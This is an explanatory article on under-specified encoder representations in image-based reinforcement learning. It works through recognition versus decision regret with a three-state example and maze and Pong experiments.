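# Under-Specified State Representations in Reinforcement Learning

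## Encoders, decision policies and lost information

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn reward. Agents that work from camera images or game screens usually compress each image into a short list of numbers, called a representation, and use it to choose their actions. A representation is under-specific (also called "under-specified") when it lacks features on which the best action depends. An agent with such a representation can still score perfectly in training when a superficial cue in the training images substitutes for the missing features. It fails once the cue changes, and changing how it chooses actions cannot fix this unless the representation changes too.

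### States, rewards and regret

At each time step the agent's environment is in some state. For a driving agent, the state includes the positions of nearby vehicles, the colour of the traffic light and anything else that affects what happens next. The agent receives an observation, such as a camera image, rather than the state itself, and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state and gives the agent a reward, a number that may be negative. The probabilities of moving to each new state depend only on the old state and the action, and are called the dynamics. The agent chooses its actions using a policy, which assigns a probability to each action given what the agent has observed.

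Later rewards count for less than immediate ones. If the agent receives rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on, its return is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives ten steps from now adds about 0.35 to the return. The value V of a policy is its average return. The action value Q(s, a) is the average return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on. The regret of a policy is V* − V, where V* is the highest value that any policy could reach from the same observations.

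### Two parts of one agent

*Disentangling Recognition and Decision Regrets in Image-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Hüyük, Koblitz and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual image-based agent as two policies in sequence. A recognition policy, or encoder, turns the observation into a representation z, and a decision policy, or head, turns z into an action. The encoder is often a convolutional network, a kind of neural network suited to images, and the head is a smaller network on top. Some heads instead estimate the value of each action, and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate (Echchahed and Castro, 2025, *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning*).

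Designers often train the encoder and the policy head together on reward alone, so they can't tell from a poor score which network caused it. Hüyük and colleagues therefore divide regret into two parts. Recognition regret is the value lost because of the encoder, even with the best possible head. Decision regret is the further value lost because the actual head is worse than the best one for that encoder.

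### A car at a junction

Suppose a simulated car approaches a junction and has to stop if the light is red or go if it is green. In the training version of the simulator, a brick building stands beside the junction whenever the light is red and a white building whenever it is green. Cars of various makes pass by.

The colour of the light is a critical feature because it determines the best action. The makes of the other cars are irrelevant features because good driving does not depend on them. Hüyük and colleagues use the same example. The colour of the building is a spurious feature because it predicts the best action perfectly, but only in the training data. Echchahed and Castro list the colour of buildings among the details that a driving agent can safely ignore, which is true unless it happens to be correlated with the colour of the light in the training data.

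Suppose the test version of the simulator draws every building in grey but leaves the lights, traffic and rewards as before. This is an observation shift, a change in how states look while the states, dynamics and rewards stay the same. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a change in p(o | s), the probability of each observation o given the state s. The paper distinguishes this from changes in the starting states, the dynamics, the rewards and the hardware or software that executes the policy, and warns that robustness to one of these changes does not establish robustness to another. For example, a car whose encoder reads the light without error can still fail on an icy road, because ice changes the dynamics.

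Real agents do pick up cues of this kind. In *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019) trained agents on 47 levels of the video game Sonic the Hedgehog, rewarding them for moving right, and tested them on 11 unseen levels. Maps of the pixels that influenced the agents highlighted the timer and scoreboard, because elapsed time correlates with progress through a level. An agent trained on the scoreboard alone also reached the training target of 5,000 points. When Song and colleagues blacked out the scoreboard during ordinary training, the average test reward rose from 1,052 to 1,141 for one network and from 1,130 to 1,250 for another, with a spread of 40 between runs.

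The scoreboard-only agent is the more telling result because it mastered the training levels using a cue that is useless on new ones. Hiding the scoreboard helped only modestly, so the scoreboard accounts for only part of the agents' trouble on new levels. The experiment also does not show whether the ordinary agents' encoders had dropped the obstacles and enemies or had kept them alongside the timer. Answering that requires examining what an encoder merges.

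### Aliasing and sufficiency

An encoder aliases two states when it gives them the same representation. The term goes back to *Learning to Perceive and Act by Trial and Error* (Whitehead and Ballard, 1991), which used "perceptual aliasing" for cases where an agent's internal representation confounds different states of the world. *Reinforcement Learning with Perceptual Aliasing* (Chrisman, 1992) used it for situations that look alike but require different responses. In Chrisman's example, a robot can see only forward, and whether it should back up depends on whether a battery charger is behind it. *Which Mutual-Information Representation Learning Objectives are Sufficient for Control?* (Rakelly, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) counts any two states with the same representation as aliased, even if they need the same action. This wider usage is more helpful because it separates whether states merge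 from how much the merger hurts performance.

The robot has difficulty because its camera never captures the charger. An encoder can cause the same problem even when the image is complete. If it passes on only the colour of the building, then in the grey test version it gives red-light and green-light junctions the same representation, although the light is visible in every image.

In training, the same encoder did not alias any states that mattered, because brick and white buildings distinguished the two cases. Whether a representation is under-specific therefore depends on the test environment. Suppose the test simulator had instead swapped the colours, putting brick buildings at green lights. The old head would get every junction wrong, but none of the regret would be due to the encoder, because a new head on the same encoder could learn the reversed rule and drive perfectly.

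A representation is sufficient, in the basic sense, if all the states that share it have at least one optimal action in common. Rakelly and colleagues state the condition in terms of the optimal policy, which must be the same in any two states that the encoder aliases. When several actions tie for best, checking that each pair of states shares an optimal action is not enough. If the best actions are A or B in one state, B or C in another, and A or C in a third, every pair shares a best action, but no action is best in all three. Sufficiency in this sense guarantees that a good head exists, but standard training may not find it, so Rakelly and colleagues also define a stricter version based on action values.

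### Why the head cannot repair the encoder

The head receives only z. If z is the same at a red light and a green one, the head computes the same probability of braking for both. Adding layers to the head or training it longer does not change this, and neither does giving it random numbers, since they do not depend on the light.

The data processing inequality, a result in information theory, is the general form of this argument. It concerns mutual information, which is how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, usually measured in bits. One bit is enough to decide between two equally likely answers. Under the inequality, processing a signal cannot increase the information it carries about its source. A representation therefore holds at most as much information about the state as the image did, and the head's output holds at most as much as the representation.

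The statistician David Blackwell linked results about bits to results about rewards. *Comparison of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1951) treats an experiment as a source of evidence whose outcome probabilities depend on the true state of the world. Suppose a statistician can imitate experiment B by processing the outcome of experiment A, perhaps with some randomness, without knowing the true state. Blackwell proved that A is then at least as informative as B for every decision problem, meaning that any expected loss achievable with B is also achievable with A. He also proved the converse for two possible states, but left the general case open. The full equivalence is now called Blackwell's theorem. Rauh, Banerjee and colleagues (2017), in *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell Order*, state it in terms of "garbling", their word for this kind of processing.

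An encoder computes its representation from the observation, so the representation is a garbling of the observation and cannot contain any more information about the state. The best policy head on top of an encoder therefore cannot outperform the best policy that uses the images directly, whatever the rewards are.

Blackwell's theorem compares the best possible decision rules, but an agent with limited experience may never find the best rule for raw images, so the theorem alone is not a reason to do without encoders. Echchahed and Castro describe a trade-off in which too much information in the representation slows learning and too little prevents the agent from ever reaching the optimal policy. *Value Preserving State-Action Abstractions* (Abel, Umbanhowar and colleagues, 2020) makes the same point about abstraction, which can reduce the experience an agent needs but can also leave it unable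 to represent a high-value policy. The practical aim is to discard a great deal of information without losing anything critical.

### What a merged state costs

For a single decision, the cost of aliasing has a simple formula:

Loss = average over z of { E[maxₐ Q(s, a) given z] − maxₐ E[Q(s, a) given z] }

E is the average over the states that share the representation z. In the left-hand term, the agent knows the state, so it chooses the best action for each one before the average is taken. In the right-hand term, it must choose one action for all of them. Choosing separately for each state can never do worse, so the loss is never negative.

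An encoder might merge two equally likely states in which the right action earns a reward of 1 and the wrong one earns 0. An agent that knows the state always earns 1. If the states need different actions, an agent that can't tell them apart is right half the time whichever it chooses, so it earns 0.5 on average, which is 0.5 less than if it knew the state. If both states need the same action, merging them loses no reward.

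| | States need different actions | States need the same action |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward if the agent knows the state | 1 | 1 |
| Best average reward from the shared representation | 0.5 | 1 |
| Loss | 0.5 | 0 |
| Information lost about the state | 1 bit | 1 bit |

The encoder destroys one bit in both columns. Only in one of them does anybody pay for it.

Meng, Austin and Achim (2026), in *Hilbert States for Decision-Making under Partial Observability*, derive matching results for states that the agent's observations leave ambiguous, and the algebra carries over to states that an encoder merges. The loss is zero exactly when one action is optimal in every merged state with nonzero probability. If there are only two actions and two merged states, with probabilities p₁ and p₂, need different ones, the loss is the smaller of p₁Δ₁ and p₂Δ₂, where Δ₁ and Δ₂ are how much worse the wrong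 action is in each state. With equal probabilities and Δ₁ = Δ₂ = 1, the loss is again 0.5.

Erasing the same amount of information can lead to different losses. If the light is green nine times in ten, an encoder that erases its colour removes about 0.47 bits. When any mistake has a loss of 1, a car that cannot tell the colours apart should always go, and its expected loss is 0.1 per junction. If running a red light has a loss of 10 instead, and stopping at a green light still has a loss of 1, the car should always stop, and its expected loss is 0.9.

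A signal can carry more information about the state and still lead to less reward. Rauh and colleagues compare two signals about a state that takes the values 0, 1 or 2. No action is rewarded in state 0, while states 1 and 2 each give a reward of 1 for a different action. Calculated from the probabilities they give, the first signal carries about 0.66 bits about the state and the second about 0.31. Yet acting on the first signal yields an average reward of 3/8, compared with 1/2 for the second. Most of the first signal's extra information helps identify state 0, where the choice of action makes no difference. Measuring how much information an encoder preserves is therefore not enough to establish how well an agent could act on that information.

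The formula compares the agent with one that knows the true state. All of the loss comes from the encoder if the image shows everything that matters. But if fog hides the light from the camera, part of the loss comes from the camera, and no encoder can remove that part.

### Memory and random actions

Aliasing can reduce reward far more over many steps than in a single decision, but over many steps an agent also has ways to recover part of the loss. *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* (Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, 1994) proposed that agents with ambiguous observations should consider randomised policies. Its main example has two states that look identical. In the first state, action A gives a reward of R and moves the agent to the second, where action B gives R and moves it back. In either state, the wrong action gives −R and leaves the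 agent where it is.

With R = 1 and γ = 0.9, an agent that can tell the states apart earns a return of 10. An agent that always takes the same action earns at best 1 once and then −1 forever, a return of −8, because repeating the action keeps it in the state where that action is wrong. Choosing A or B with equal probability gives an average return of 0. Alternating between them earns at worst −1 once and then 1 forever, a return of 8. Since all these returns scale with R, Singh and colleagues conclude that confusing just two states can reduce the return by an arbitrarily large amount.

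Randomising helps here only because it keeps the agent from getting stuck. In a one-off choice it gains nothing, since the expected reward of a random choice is an average of what the separate actions earn. Alternating requires memory of the previous step. Many agents have some memory because they feed the last few images to the encoder together or use a network that carries information forward in time. An agent can use memory to recover a missing feature only when its history contains some information about that feature.

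### Two meanings of "underspecified"

In machine learning, "underspecified" can also refer to a different problem. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training setting. Those models may behave very differently elsewhere. In tests on medical images, language, health records and other applications, they found that changing the random seed, which fixes the random numbers used in training, could change how a model behaved outside the training setting.

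Underspecification is a property of the training set-up, while under-specificity is a property of one encoder in one test environment. The two connect in the car example, where an encoder that reads the light and an encoder that reads the building both earn a perfect score in training, so reward does not favor the one that reads the light. Song and colleagues constructed a mathematical case of this, a linear control task in which the agent observed two transformed copies of the state. One copy's transformation never changed, while the other copy was larger and its transformation differed from level to level. On a single training level, a controller performed optimally with any share α of its reliance on the stable copy and the remaining 1 − α on the changing copy, but only α = 1 carries over to all other levels.

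An intermediate α keeps the useful signal and mixes in a misleading one. Similarly, an over-specific encoder representation retains the critical features but also includes others that cause the head to choose worse actions, so most of the regret is decision regret. Underspecified training can produce a representation that loses critical features, one that is over-specific, or one with neither fault.

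An encoder can also become under-specific when training is not underspecified. If glare hid the light in some training images while the building always stayed in view, the building would be the better predictor in training, and a procedure that rewards accuracy would favour it every time. D'Amour and colleagues call this a structural failure. Their example is a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the surgical ink doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. Repeated training runs help distinguish the two situations. In a structural failure, all the runs should show the same defect in a new setting, whereas underspecified training produces runs that perform alike in training but differently in the new setting.

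## A three-state task with an encoder that reads only colour

In the car example, an encoder that read the colour of the building worked perfectly in training but was useless once every building was grey. A task with only three states is small enough that we can calculate the loss from such a failure and how much of it a new head could recover. Hüyük and colleagues designed a three-state task to illustrate their two kinds of regret.

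### Formulas for the two regrets

Write ρ for an encoder, π for a head, and V(ρ, π) for the average return of an agent that combines them. V* is the highest value that any encoder and head can reach together. For a particular encoder ρ₀ and head π₀, Hüyük and colleagues, whose paper appeared in the *Reinforcement Learning Journal* in 2025, use these definitions:

Total regret = V* − V(ρ₀, π₀)

Recognition regret = V* − max over π of V(ρ₀, π)

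Decision regret = max over π of V(ρ₀, π) − V(ρ₀, π₀)

The maximum over π is the value of the best head on the encoder ρ₀. Recognition regret subtracts this value and decision regret adds it, so it cancels in their sum, leaving the total regret. For example, if the best possible agent earns 10, the best head on this encoder earns 7 and the actual agent earns 6, then recognition regret is 3, decision regret is 1 and total regret is 4. Neither recognition regret nor decision regret can be negative, because fixing the encoder narrows the choice of agents and fixing the head narrows it further.

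*Decision-Sufficient State Representations* (Shen and Li, 2026) makes a similar split for language-model agents that keep only a short written memory. It separates the loss due to the memory's size from the loss due to what the agent chose to write down.

### Three states and two actions

The states are 0, 1 and 2, and the actions are 0 and 1. The agent earns a reward of 1 in state 2 and 0 elsewhere.

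| Current state | Reward | Next state after action 0 | Next state after action 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The best policy is to choose action 0 in state 2 and action 1 in the other two states. Training starts in state 0, so under this policy the agent visits states 0, 1, 2, 1, 2 and so on, earning a reward every second step. With γ = 0.9, the value of state 0 is γ² + γ⁴ + γ⁶ + … = 0.81/(1 − 0.81) = 4.263. From state 1, every reward arrives one step sooner, so the value is 0.9/0.19 = 4.737.

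The agent sees the state's number only as a noisy picture of the digit, with the current time step in black in the top right corner. In training, the digit 0 is always red, 1 is always green and 2 is always blue.

An encoder could identify the state from the digit's shape, its colour, or the time step alone. The time step is enough because training always starts in state 0 and transitions are deterministic, so an agent following the best policy reaches the same state at a given time step in every episode. An agent can get a perfect training score with any of these three encoders, so the task is a small example of underspecified training.

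### Small errors in both parts

Before changing the images, Hüyük and colleagues calculate the effect of small errors in both parts of the agent. Their encoder outputs the correct state label with probability 0.9 and otherwise outputs one of the three labels at random. The best head still follows the policy above, but it sometimes acts on a wrong label. The value from state 0 falls from 4.263 to 3.992, so recognition regret is 0.271.

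They then add a head that chooses its action at random one time in ten. They calculate a new value of 3.680 and a decision regret of 0.312 by adding the error rates of the encoder and the head. This slightly overstates the chance of a wrong action, since a random action sometimes replaces one that was already wrong. Without that approximation, the value is 3.705 and decision regret is 0.287. Either way, the encoder and the head contribute about equally to the total regret, which the total alone would not show.

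### Turning the digits grey

In the test environment, the digits are grey and the agent starts in state 1. (The appendix swaps the two starting states, but its numbers fit only this reading.) The digits' shapes are still visible, so an encoder that reads them loses nothing, and the optimal value is 4.737.

The encoder that reads colour outputs 0 for red, 1 for green and 2 for blue. Hüyük and colleagues assume that it outputs a random label when there are no coloured pixels. It made no mistakes in training, but its output in the grey test is unrelated to the state.

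The head from training takes action 1 when the label is 0 or 1, and action 0 when the label is 2. Since the three labels are now equally likely in every state, the agent takes action 1 with probability 2/3 and action 0 with probability 1/3 wherever it is. If v₀, v₁ and v₂ are the values of starting in each state, then:

v₀ = 0.9 × (⅓v₀ + ⅔v₁)

v₁ = 0.9 × (⅓v₀ + ⅔v₂)

v₂ = 1 + 0.9 × (⅔v₀ + ⅓v₁)

The first equation simplifies to v₀ = (6/7)v₁. Putting that into the second gives v₂ = (26/21)v₁, and the third then gives v₁ = 210/89 = 2.360. Total regret is therefore 4.737 − 2.360 = 2.377, about half of what the agent could have earned.

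A new head could recover some of this. Because the labels are random, it cannot distinguish the states and can only set how often the agent takes each action. The best policy is to take action 1 every time, which is wrong only in state 2, where it sends the agent to state 0 instead of state 1 and adds one step to each round trip. The agent visits 1, 2, 0, 1, 2, 0, …, and its value is γ + γ⁴ + γ⁷ + … = 0.9/(1 − 0.729) = 3.321.

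Recognition regret is then 4.737 − 3.321 = 1.416, and decision regret is 3.321 − 2.360 = 0.961. The agents rank in the same order by long-run reward rate. The best agent earns a reward every second step, and the best head on the colour encoder earns one every third step. The head from training earns four in every 17 steps, because it still responds to a label that has become noise.

### A slip in the published calculation

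The appendix to the April 2025 preprint by Hüyük and colleagues gives a different split, 1.748 for recognition regret and 0.629 for decision regret, because of an arithmetic slip. It gives the value of always taking action 1 as 2.989, which is the value from state 0 (0.81/0.271), but the other values in the comparison are for an agent that starts in state 1. The appendix has the correct series for state 1, γ + γ⁴ + …, but that series sums to 3.321, not 2.989.

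The appendix's total of 2.377 is correct because the value of the best head cancels out of it. The error only attributes some of the head's regret to the encoder, whose share should be 60% rather than 74%. Recognition regret is still the larger part, so the conclusion that the colour encoder is under-specific in this test still holds.

That 60% share also depends on what the encoder does when it finds no colour. If it always output 0 instead of guessing, the old head would take action 1 every time. This is the best available policy, so all of the regret would be recognition regret. If the encoder always output 2, the old head would take action 0 every time. The agent would move to state 0, stay there and earn nothing, so decision regret would be 3.321.

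Recognition regret is 1.416 in all of these cases because the representation is equally uninformative in each. But if the encoder always output 2, most of the regret would be decision regret, and a rule based on the larger share would classify the representation as over-specific even though it contains no information about the state. The amount of recognition regret is a more reliable sign of missing information than its share of total regret.

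The figure of 1.416 also depends on the head responding only to the current representation. A head that could count steps would need no information from the image, because it could take actions 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on from the known starting state and earn the full 4.737.

### An encoder that reads only the time stamp

Hüyük and colleagues' other encoder reads the time in the corner of the image and ignores the digit. It outputs 0 at the start, then 1 at odd time steps and 2 at even ones. In training, these labels match the true states exactly as long as the agent follows the best policy.

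In the test, the time stamp looks the same as before, so the encoder produces the same labels and the trained head produces the same actions. But the agent now starts one state further along, so most of those actions are wrong.

| Time step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Action of the head from training | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| State in training | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
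| State in the test | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Action of the best new head | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| State in the test with the new head | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

With the old head, the agent passes through state 2 once, at time step 1, and then moves between states 0 and 1 forever. Its value is 0.9 and its regret is 4.737 − 0.9 = 3.837. A new head on the same encoder can produce the best possible sequence of states, with a value of 4.737, by taking action 1 for labels 0 and 2 and action 0 for label 1. Recognition regret is therefore zero, and all 3.837 is decision regret.

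The agent that reads the time stamp does much worse in the test than the agent that reads colour, but retraining its head recovers all the lost value. Retraining the colour agent's head raises its value from 2.360 to 3.321, and any further gain requires a different encoder or some memory.

Hüyük and colleagues call the time-stamp representation over-specific because each time belongs to a single image, while many images share the same digit. The label fits their formulas better than it fits the idea of a representation with too many features, because this encoder does not read the digit. It supports a perfect policy only because the time happens to reveal the state. Although the formulas assign the whole loss to the head, the obvious improvement here is an encoder that reads the digit, so a high decision regret does not mean that a designer should replace the head.

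### The same encoders in other tests

The test environment changes both the colours and the starting state, but only the colour change is an observation shift. Making one change at a time shows which encoder each change affects. The table gives recognition regret and then decision regret for the head from training, calculated with the same equations.

| Test environment | Encoder that reads the digit's shape | Encoder that reads colour | Encoder that reads the time stamp |
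|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits, start in state 0 (as in training) | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| Grey digits, start in state 0 | 0 and 0 | 1.27 and 0.97 | 0 and 0 |
| Coloured digits, start in state 1 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 3.84 |
| Grey digits, start in state 1 | 0 and 0 | 1.42 and 0.96 | 0 and 3.84 |

Removing the colour harms only the colour encoder, whichever state the agent starts in. This encoder is the same in all four tests, but it is under-specific in the two grey ones and has no regret in the two coloured ones. The new starting state harms only the agent that reads the time stamp.

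The time-stamp encoder can also have recognition regret in a suitable test. Suppose the agent starts in state 0 half the time and in state 1 the other half. Action 1 is the best first move from either state and leads to state 1 or state 2. The best next move is action 1 in state 1 and action 0 in state 2, but the time stamp is the same in both. A head that receives only the time stamp cannot choose correctly in both states, so some of the regret is now due to the encoder. The fixed starting state had hidden the missing information, much as the coloured digits did for the colour encoder.

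Whether an encoder is under-specific in a test therefore depends on which states it merges, whether the agent meets those states in that test, and whether they need different actions. In this task, all three follow from a table of six transitions. For trained networks, nobody can solve for the best head by hand, so Hüyük and colleagues estimate its value by training a new head in the test environment.

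## Mazes with coloured doors and Pong with a frame counter

Training a new head replaces the exact calculation used in the three-state task. To estimate an agent's decision regret, we freeze its encoder, train a new head on it and compare the new head's score with the old one's. If we do this in the environment where the agent trained, the new head will probably do no better, because the old one was already trained in much the same way. The estimate will then be close to zero whatever the true regret. Hüyük and colleagues therefore train the two heads in different environments.

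### Estimating regret with three agents

The estimate compares the scores of three agents in the test environment:

- The original agent learned both its encoder and its head in the training environment.
- The refitted agent has the original encoder, now frozen, and a new head that learned in the test environment.
- The reference agent learned both parts in the test environment.

Recognition regret ≈ reference score − refitted score

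Decision regret ≈ refitted score − original score

The sum, which equals the reference score minus the original score, estimates what Hüyük and colleagues call generalization regret, the gap between the original agent and the best possible agent in the test environment. The reference agent stands in for the best possible agent, so if it learns badly, the estimates of generalization regret and recognition regret are both too low.

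Hüyük and colleagues checked the head-retraining step on agents with built-in faults. Some agents had to act at random on 10% to 50% of steps, and most of their regret was decision regret. Others received images with 10% to 50% of the pixel values blanked out, and most of their regret was recognition regret. Both results held in a maze game and in the Atari game Pong.

Generalization regret differs from the more common generalization error, which *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Ballas and Pineau, 2018) defines as an agent's training score minus its test score. Generalization error combines the agent's failings with any difference in difficulty between the two environments. In the three-state task, the encoder that reads the digit's shape supports a perfect policy in both environments, worth 4.263 in training and 4.737 in the test.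 Its generalization regret is zero, but its generalization error is −0.474 because the test starts closer to the reward.

Generalization error can also be small when an agent fails in both the training and test environments. Cherepanov, Zelezetsky and colleagues (2026) warn of this in *KAGE-Bench*, which tests agents in a platform game where only the appearance of the images changes. Generalization regret would reveal this failure if the reference agent succeeds.

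### Red, green and blue doors

In the maze experiment, a wall with a locked door separates the agent from its goal. The agent has to pick up a key, unlock the door and walk through. The door is equally likely to be at the north end, the centre or the south end of the wall. In training, the key and door are red when the door is in the north, green when it is in the centre and blue when it is in the south. In the test, they are always grey.

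An agent can therefore solve every training maze by memorising one route per colour, without locating the door. Hüyük and colleagues controlled which features were available by placing a fixed filter in front of each agent's encoder, and they counted the filter as part of the encoder. Identity leaves the image unchanged. HideColors paints every key and door grey. HideDoor adds false doors in the same colour as the real one, which hides the real door's position but not its colour. An appendix adds Blind, which combines HideColors and HideDoor, and OneHot, which gives every combination of object and colour its own code.

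Hüyük and colleagues scale the rewards so that regret is at most 1. The table gives averages over five training runs, with one standard deviation in brackets.

| Agent | Regret in training | Generalization regret | Recognition part | Decision part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | 0.002 (0.003) | 0.911 (0.171) | 0.264 (0.388) | 0.647 (0.365) |
| HideColors | 0.000 (0.000) | 0.000 (0.000) | 0.000 (0.000) | 0.000 (0.000) |
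| HideDoor | 0.070 (0.126) | 0.837 (0.157) | 0.607 (0.227) | 0.230 (0.217) |
| Blind | 0.279 (0.121) | 0.279 (0.121) | 0.256 (0.101) | 0.023 (0.028) |
| OneHot | 0.002 (0.003) | 0.968 (0.059) | 0.536 (0.342) | 0.432 (0.297) |

Identity and HideDoor lose similar amounts in the test, but a new head recovers most of Identity's loss and only about a quarter of HideDoor's. Hüyük and colleagues therefore classify Identity as over-specific and HideDoor as under-specific. They also measured the average distance between each agent's representations of different mazes. HideDoor's representations differ only between colours, while Identity's differ between almost all the mazes. Identity's representations of the grey mazes are especially far from the rest, which helps explain why a head trained on coloured doors could not use them.

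### What the averages conceal

The standard deviation of Identity's recognition regret, 0.388, is larger than the average, 0.264. Five regrets between 0 and 1 with that average and spread must include one of at least 0.72, and the other four must average 0.15 or less. So in at least one run a new head recovered little of the loss, and the rule that classifies Identity as over-specific on average would classify that run's encoder as under-specific. Unless the new head in that run failed to learn, the same training procedure produced both kinds of encoder, depending on the random seed. This is expected from underspecified training, since door colour and door position predict reward equally well.

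In the test, the appendix's two agents, HideDoor and Blind, receive the same images, with grey doors and no sign of which is real. HideDoor's recognition regret is 0.607, but Blind's is only 0.256. Blind can do fairly well without knowing the door's position, perhaps by trying the doors until one opens, so the hidden position explains at most about 0.256 of HideDoor's recognition regret. The remaining 0.35 must come from how HideDoor's network processes grey objects, which were absent from its training, or from a new head that did not learn well.

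Blind is also an example of an agent whose generalization error is misleading. Its filter makes the training and test images identical, so its score is the same in both and its generalization error is zero, although it loses more than a quarter of the attainable reward. (Its generalization regret is above zero only because the comparison is with an agent that can see the door.)

Hüyük and colleagues call OneHot "extremely over-specific", and its filter preserves everything in the image. But its recognition regret is higher than its decision regret, so by their rule it would count as under-specific, although the spreads are too wide to establish which regret is larger. The separate codes may explain the high recognition regret. The inputs for a grey key and a grey door are zero in every training image, so training never adjusts their weights. In the test, the encoder passes on information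 about the door only through weights that still have their random initial values.

### A clock in Pong

For their second experiment, Hüyük and colleagues removed all randomness from Pong and ended each game at the first point. They added a frame counter, a white bar along the top of the screen that grew by one pixel per frame. They also added a second picture beside the game, which they call a distraction. A fixed network with random weights generated this picture from the positions of the ball and paddles. Each game used one of two such networks, and they replaced both to test with new distractions.

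The other test starts the game from a new state by having the agent do nothing for a random 1 to 21 frames while the counter stays at zero. Zhang and colleagues had similarly tested agents on unseen starting states, using random seeds that training had not included.

Four agents saw different parts of the screen. All of them had a regret of 0.023 or less in training.

| Agent | Visible parts of the screen | New starting states: recognition and decision regret | New distractions: recognition and decision regret |
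|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Game, counter and distraction | 0.003 and 0.652 | 0.002 and 0.696 |
| NoCounter | Game and distraction | 0.000 and 0.001 | 0.001 and 0.641 |
| JustGameField | Game | 0.001 and 0.000 | 0.001 and 0.005 |
| JustCounter | Counter | 0.737 and 0.217 | 0.002 and 0.021 |

JustCounter's total regret for new starting states is 0.954, with a spread of only 0.006 between runs. The split between recognition and decision regret is less certain, with a spread of about 0.15 on each part, but recognition regret is clearly larger. NoCounter's total regret for new distractions is 0.642, with a spread of 0.263, and nearly all of it is decision regret.

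JustCounter is under-specific in the Pong test because the starting state varies. The same counter reading can follow any of 21 delays, with the ball and paddles in different places, and a head that receives only the counter has to play the same way after all of them. With a single fixed delay, a new head could in principle have learned one winning sequence, and JustCounter's recognition regret would have been close to zero. Similarly, the time-stamp encoder in the three-state task had no recognition regret as long as every test began in the same state.

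NoCounter's low recognition regret shows that the representation still contained enough information to play well, but not that the encoder took this information from the game itself. Hüyük and colleagues built the distractions to contain all the information in the game state, so a new head could succeed whether the encoder had kept the game, the distraction or a mixture of the two.

### Shrinking the representation

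An obvious remedy for an over-specific representation is to make it smaller. Hüyük and colleagues tried this on Identity in the mazes, reducing the number of channels in the encoder's output from 64 to as few as 1. They ran each version ten times instead of five because training became unstable at the smallest sizes.

Decision regret fell as intended, but recognition regret rose and the total did not improve. The smaller encoders relied on the colour of the key and door. In training, colour and position each distinguish the same three mazes, so each carries about 1.58 bits and either makes the other redundant. A small encoder can drop either one without losing any reward. Limiting its size encourages it to drop information, but nothing in the training data favours keeping the position.

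Recognition regret rose only slightly until the encoder had fewer than 16 channels. Hüyük and colleagues suggest stopping at 16 and dealing with the irrelevant features by other means, such as training methods that teach the encoder to ignore them. From the total regret alone, the number of channels would have seemed to make no difference.

Choosing the size in this way requires access to the test environment, and anyone who can train a reference agent there could use that agent instead. The estimates are therefore most useful when the test environment represents a wider class of changes, for example when a designer simulates one new colour scheme to find out why an agent might fail on others.

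### Observational overfitting in two forms

Song and colleagues introduced the term "observational overfitting" for agents that fit properties of the training images which have no bearing on how the environment works. Their model covers only observation shifts and writes the observation in level θ as

observation = h(f(s), g_θ(s))

Here s is the state, f produces the parts of the image that look the same in every level, such as the character and its enemies, and g_θ produces the parts that differ between levels, such as the background. The function h combines them into one image. A policy that never responds to g_θ performs equally well in every level.

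This model covers how much the policy depends on g_θ, but not whether the encoder still passes on f. Hüyük and colleagues consider both, and so divide observational overfitting into over-specific and under-specific forms.

By their own definition, though, observational overfitting applies only to observation shifts, such as the grey doors and the new distractions. The new starting states in Pong are not observation shifts, so JustCounter, the clearest under-specific agent there, is not strictly an example of it.

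In a test similar to the filters, Song and colleagues also showed agents only the output of g_θ in a simple control task and counted how many training levels each network could master. A small convolutional network mastered 30 levels but not 50, a deeper one mastered 2 but not 5, and the largest failed even with 2. With enough varied levels, an agent that relies only on changing features can no longer score perfectly in training, so its low training reward reveals the problem. The maze experiment had only three colours to memorise, which made a blind strategy unusually easy to learn.

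### Blindness by design

HideDoor and JustCounter are under-specific because their filters erase the critical features before the network receives the image. Their high recognition regret shows that the method can detect under-specificity, but not that ordinary training causes it. Identity is the relevant agent for that question because it received the whole image. In Pong, Identity could have learned to use only the counter, which was sufficient in training, but its recognition regret under new starting states was 0.003. Among agents without a filter that hides something, signs of under-specificity appeared only in the mazes: in at least one full-size Identity run, in the versions with few channels, and perhaps in OneHot.

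Agents without filters commonly fail under purely visual changes. Cherepanov and colleagues trained a standard convolutional agent in their platform game, then altered the images without changing the game. Changes to brightness, hue and similar properties cut the average success rate from 0.83 to 0.11, and changes to the background cut it from 0.90 to 0.42. The benchmark does not retrain heads to measure how much of each drop comes from the encoder and how much from the head.

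Another result from the benchmark lets us partly divide this loss. A policy that only runs right and jumps succeeds in 59% of games, and because it does not use the image, a head on any encoder could carry it out. The best head on the trained encoder would therefore have a success rate of at least 0.59 under the altered brightness and hue, so at least 0.48 of the 0.72 drop in success rate is decision regret. The bound does not apply to reward, because the game penalises jumping and this policy earns about −5,000, far below the trained agent's −652 on the altered images.

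### When a new head fails to learn

Recognition regret is defined with the best possible head, but the experiment uses the head that training found. If that head is poor, the refitted agent scores too low, and the shortfall counts as recognition regret. The total regret stays the same, but some of it is attributed to the encoder when the cause is a poorly trained head.

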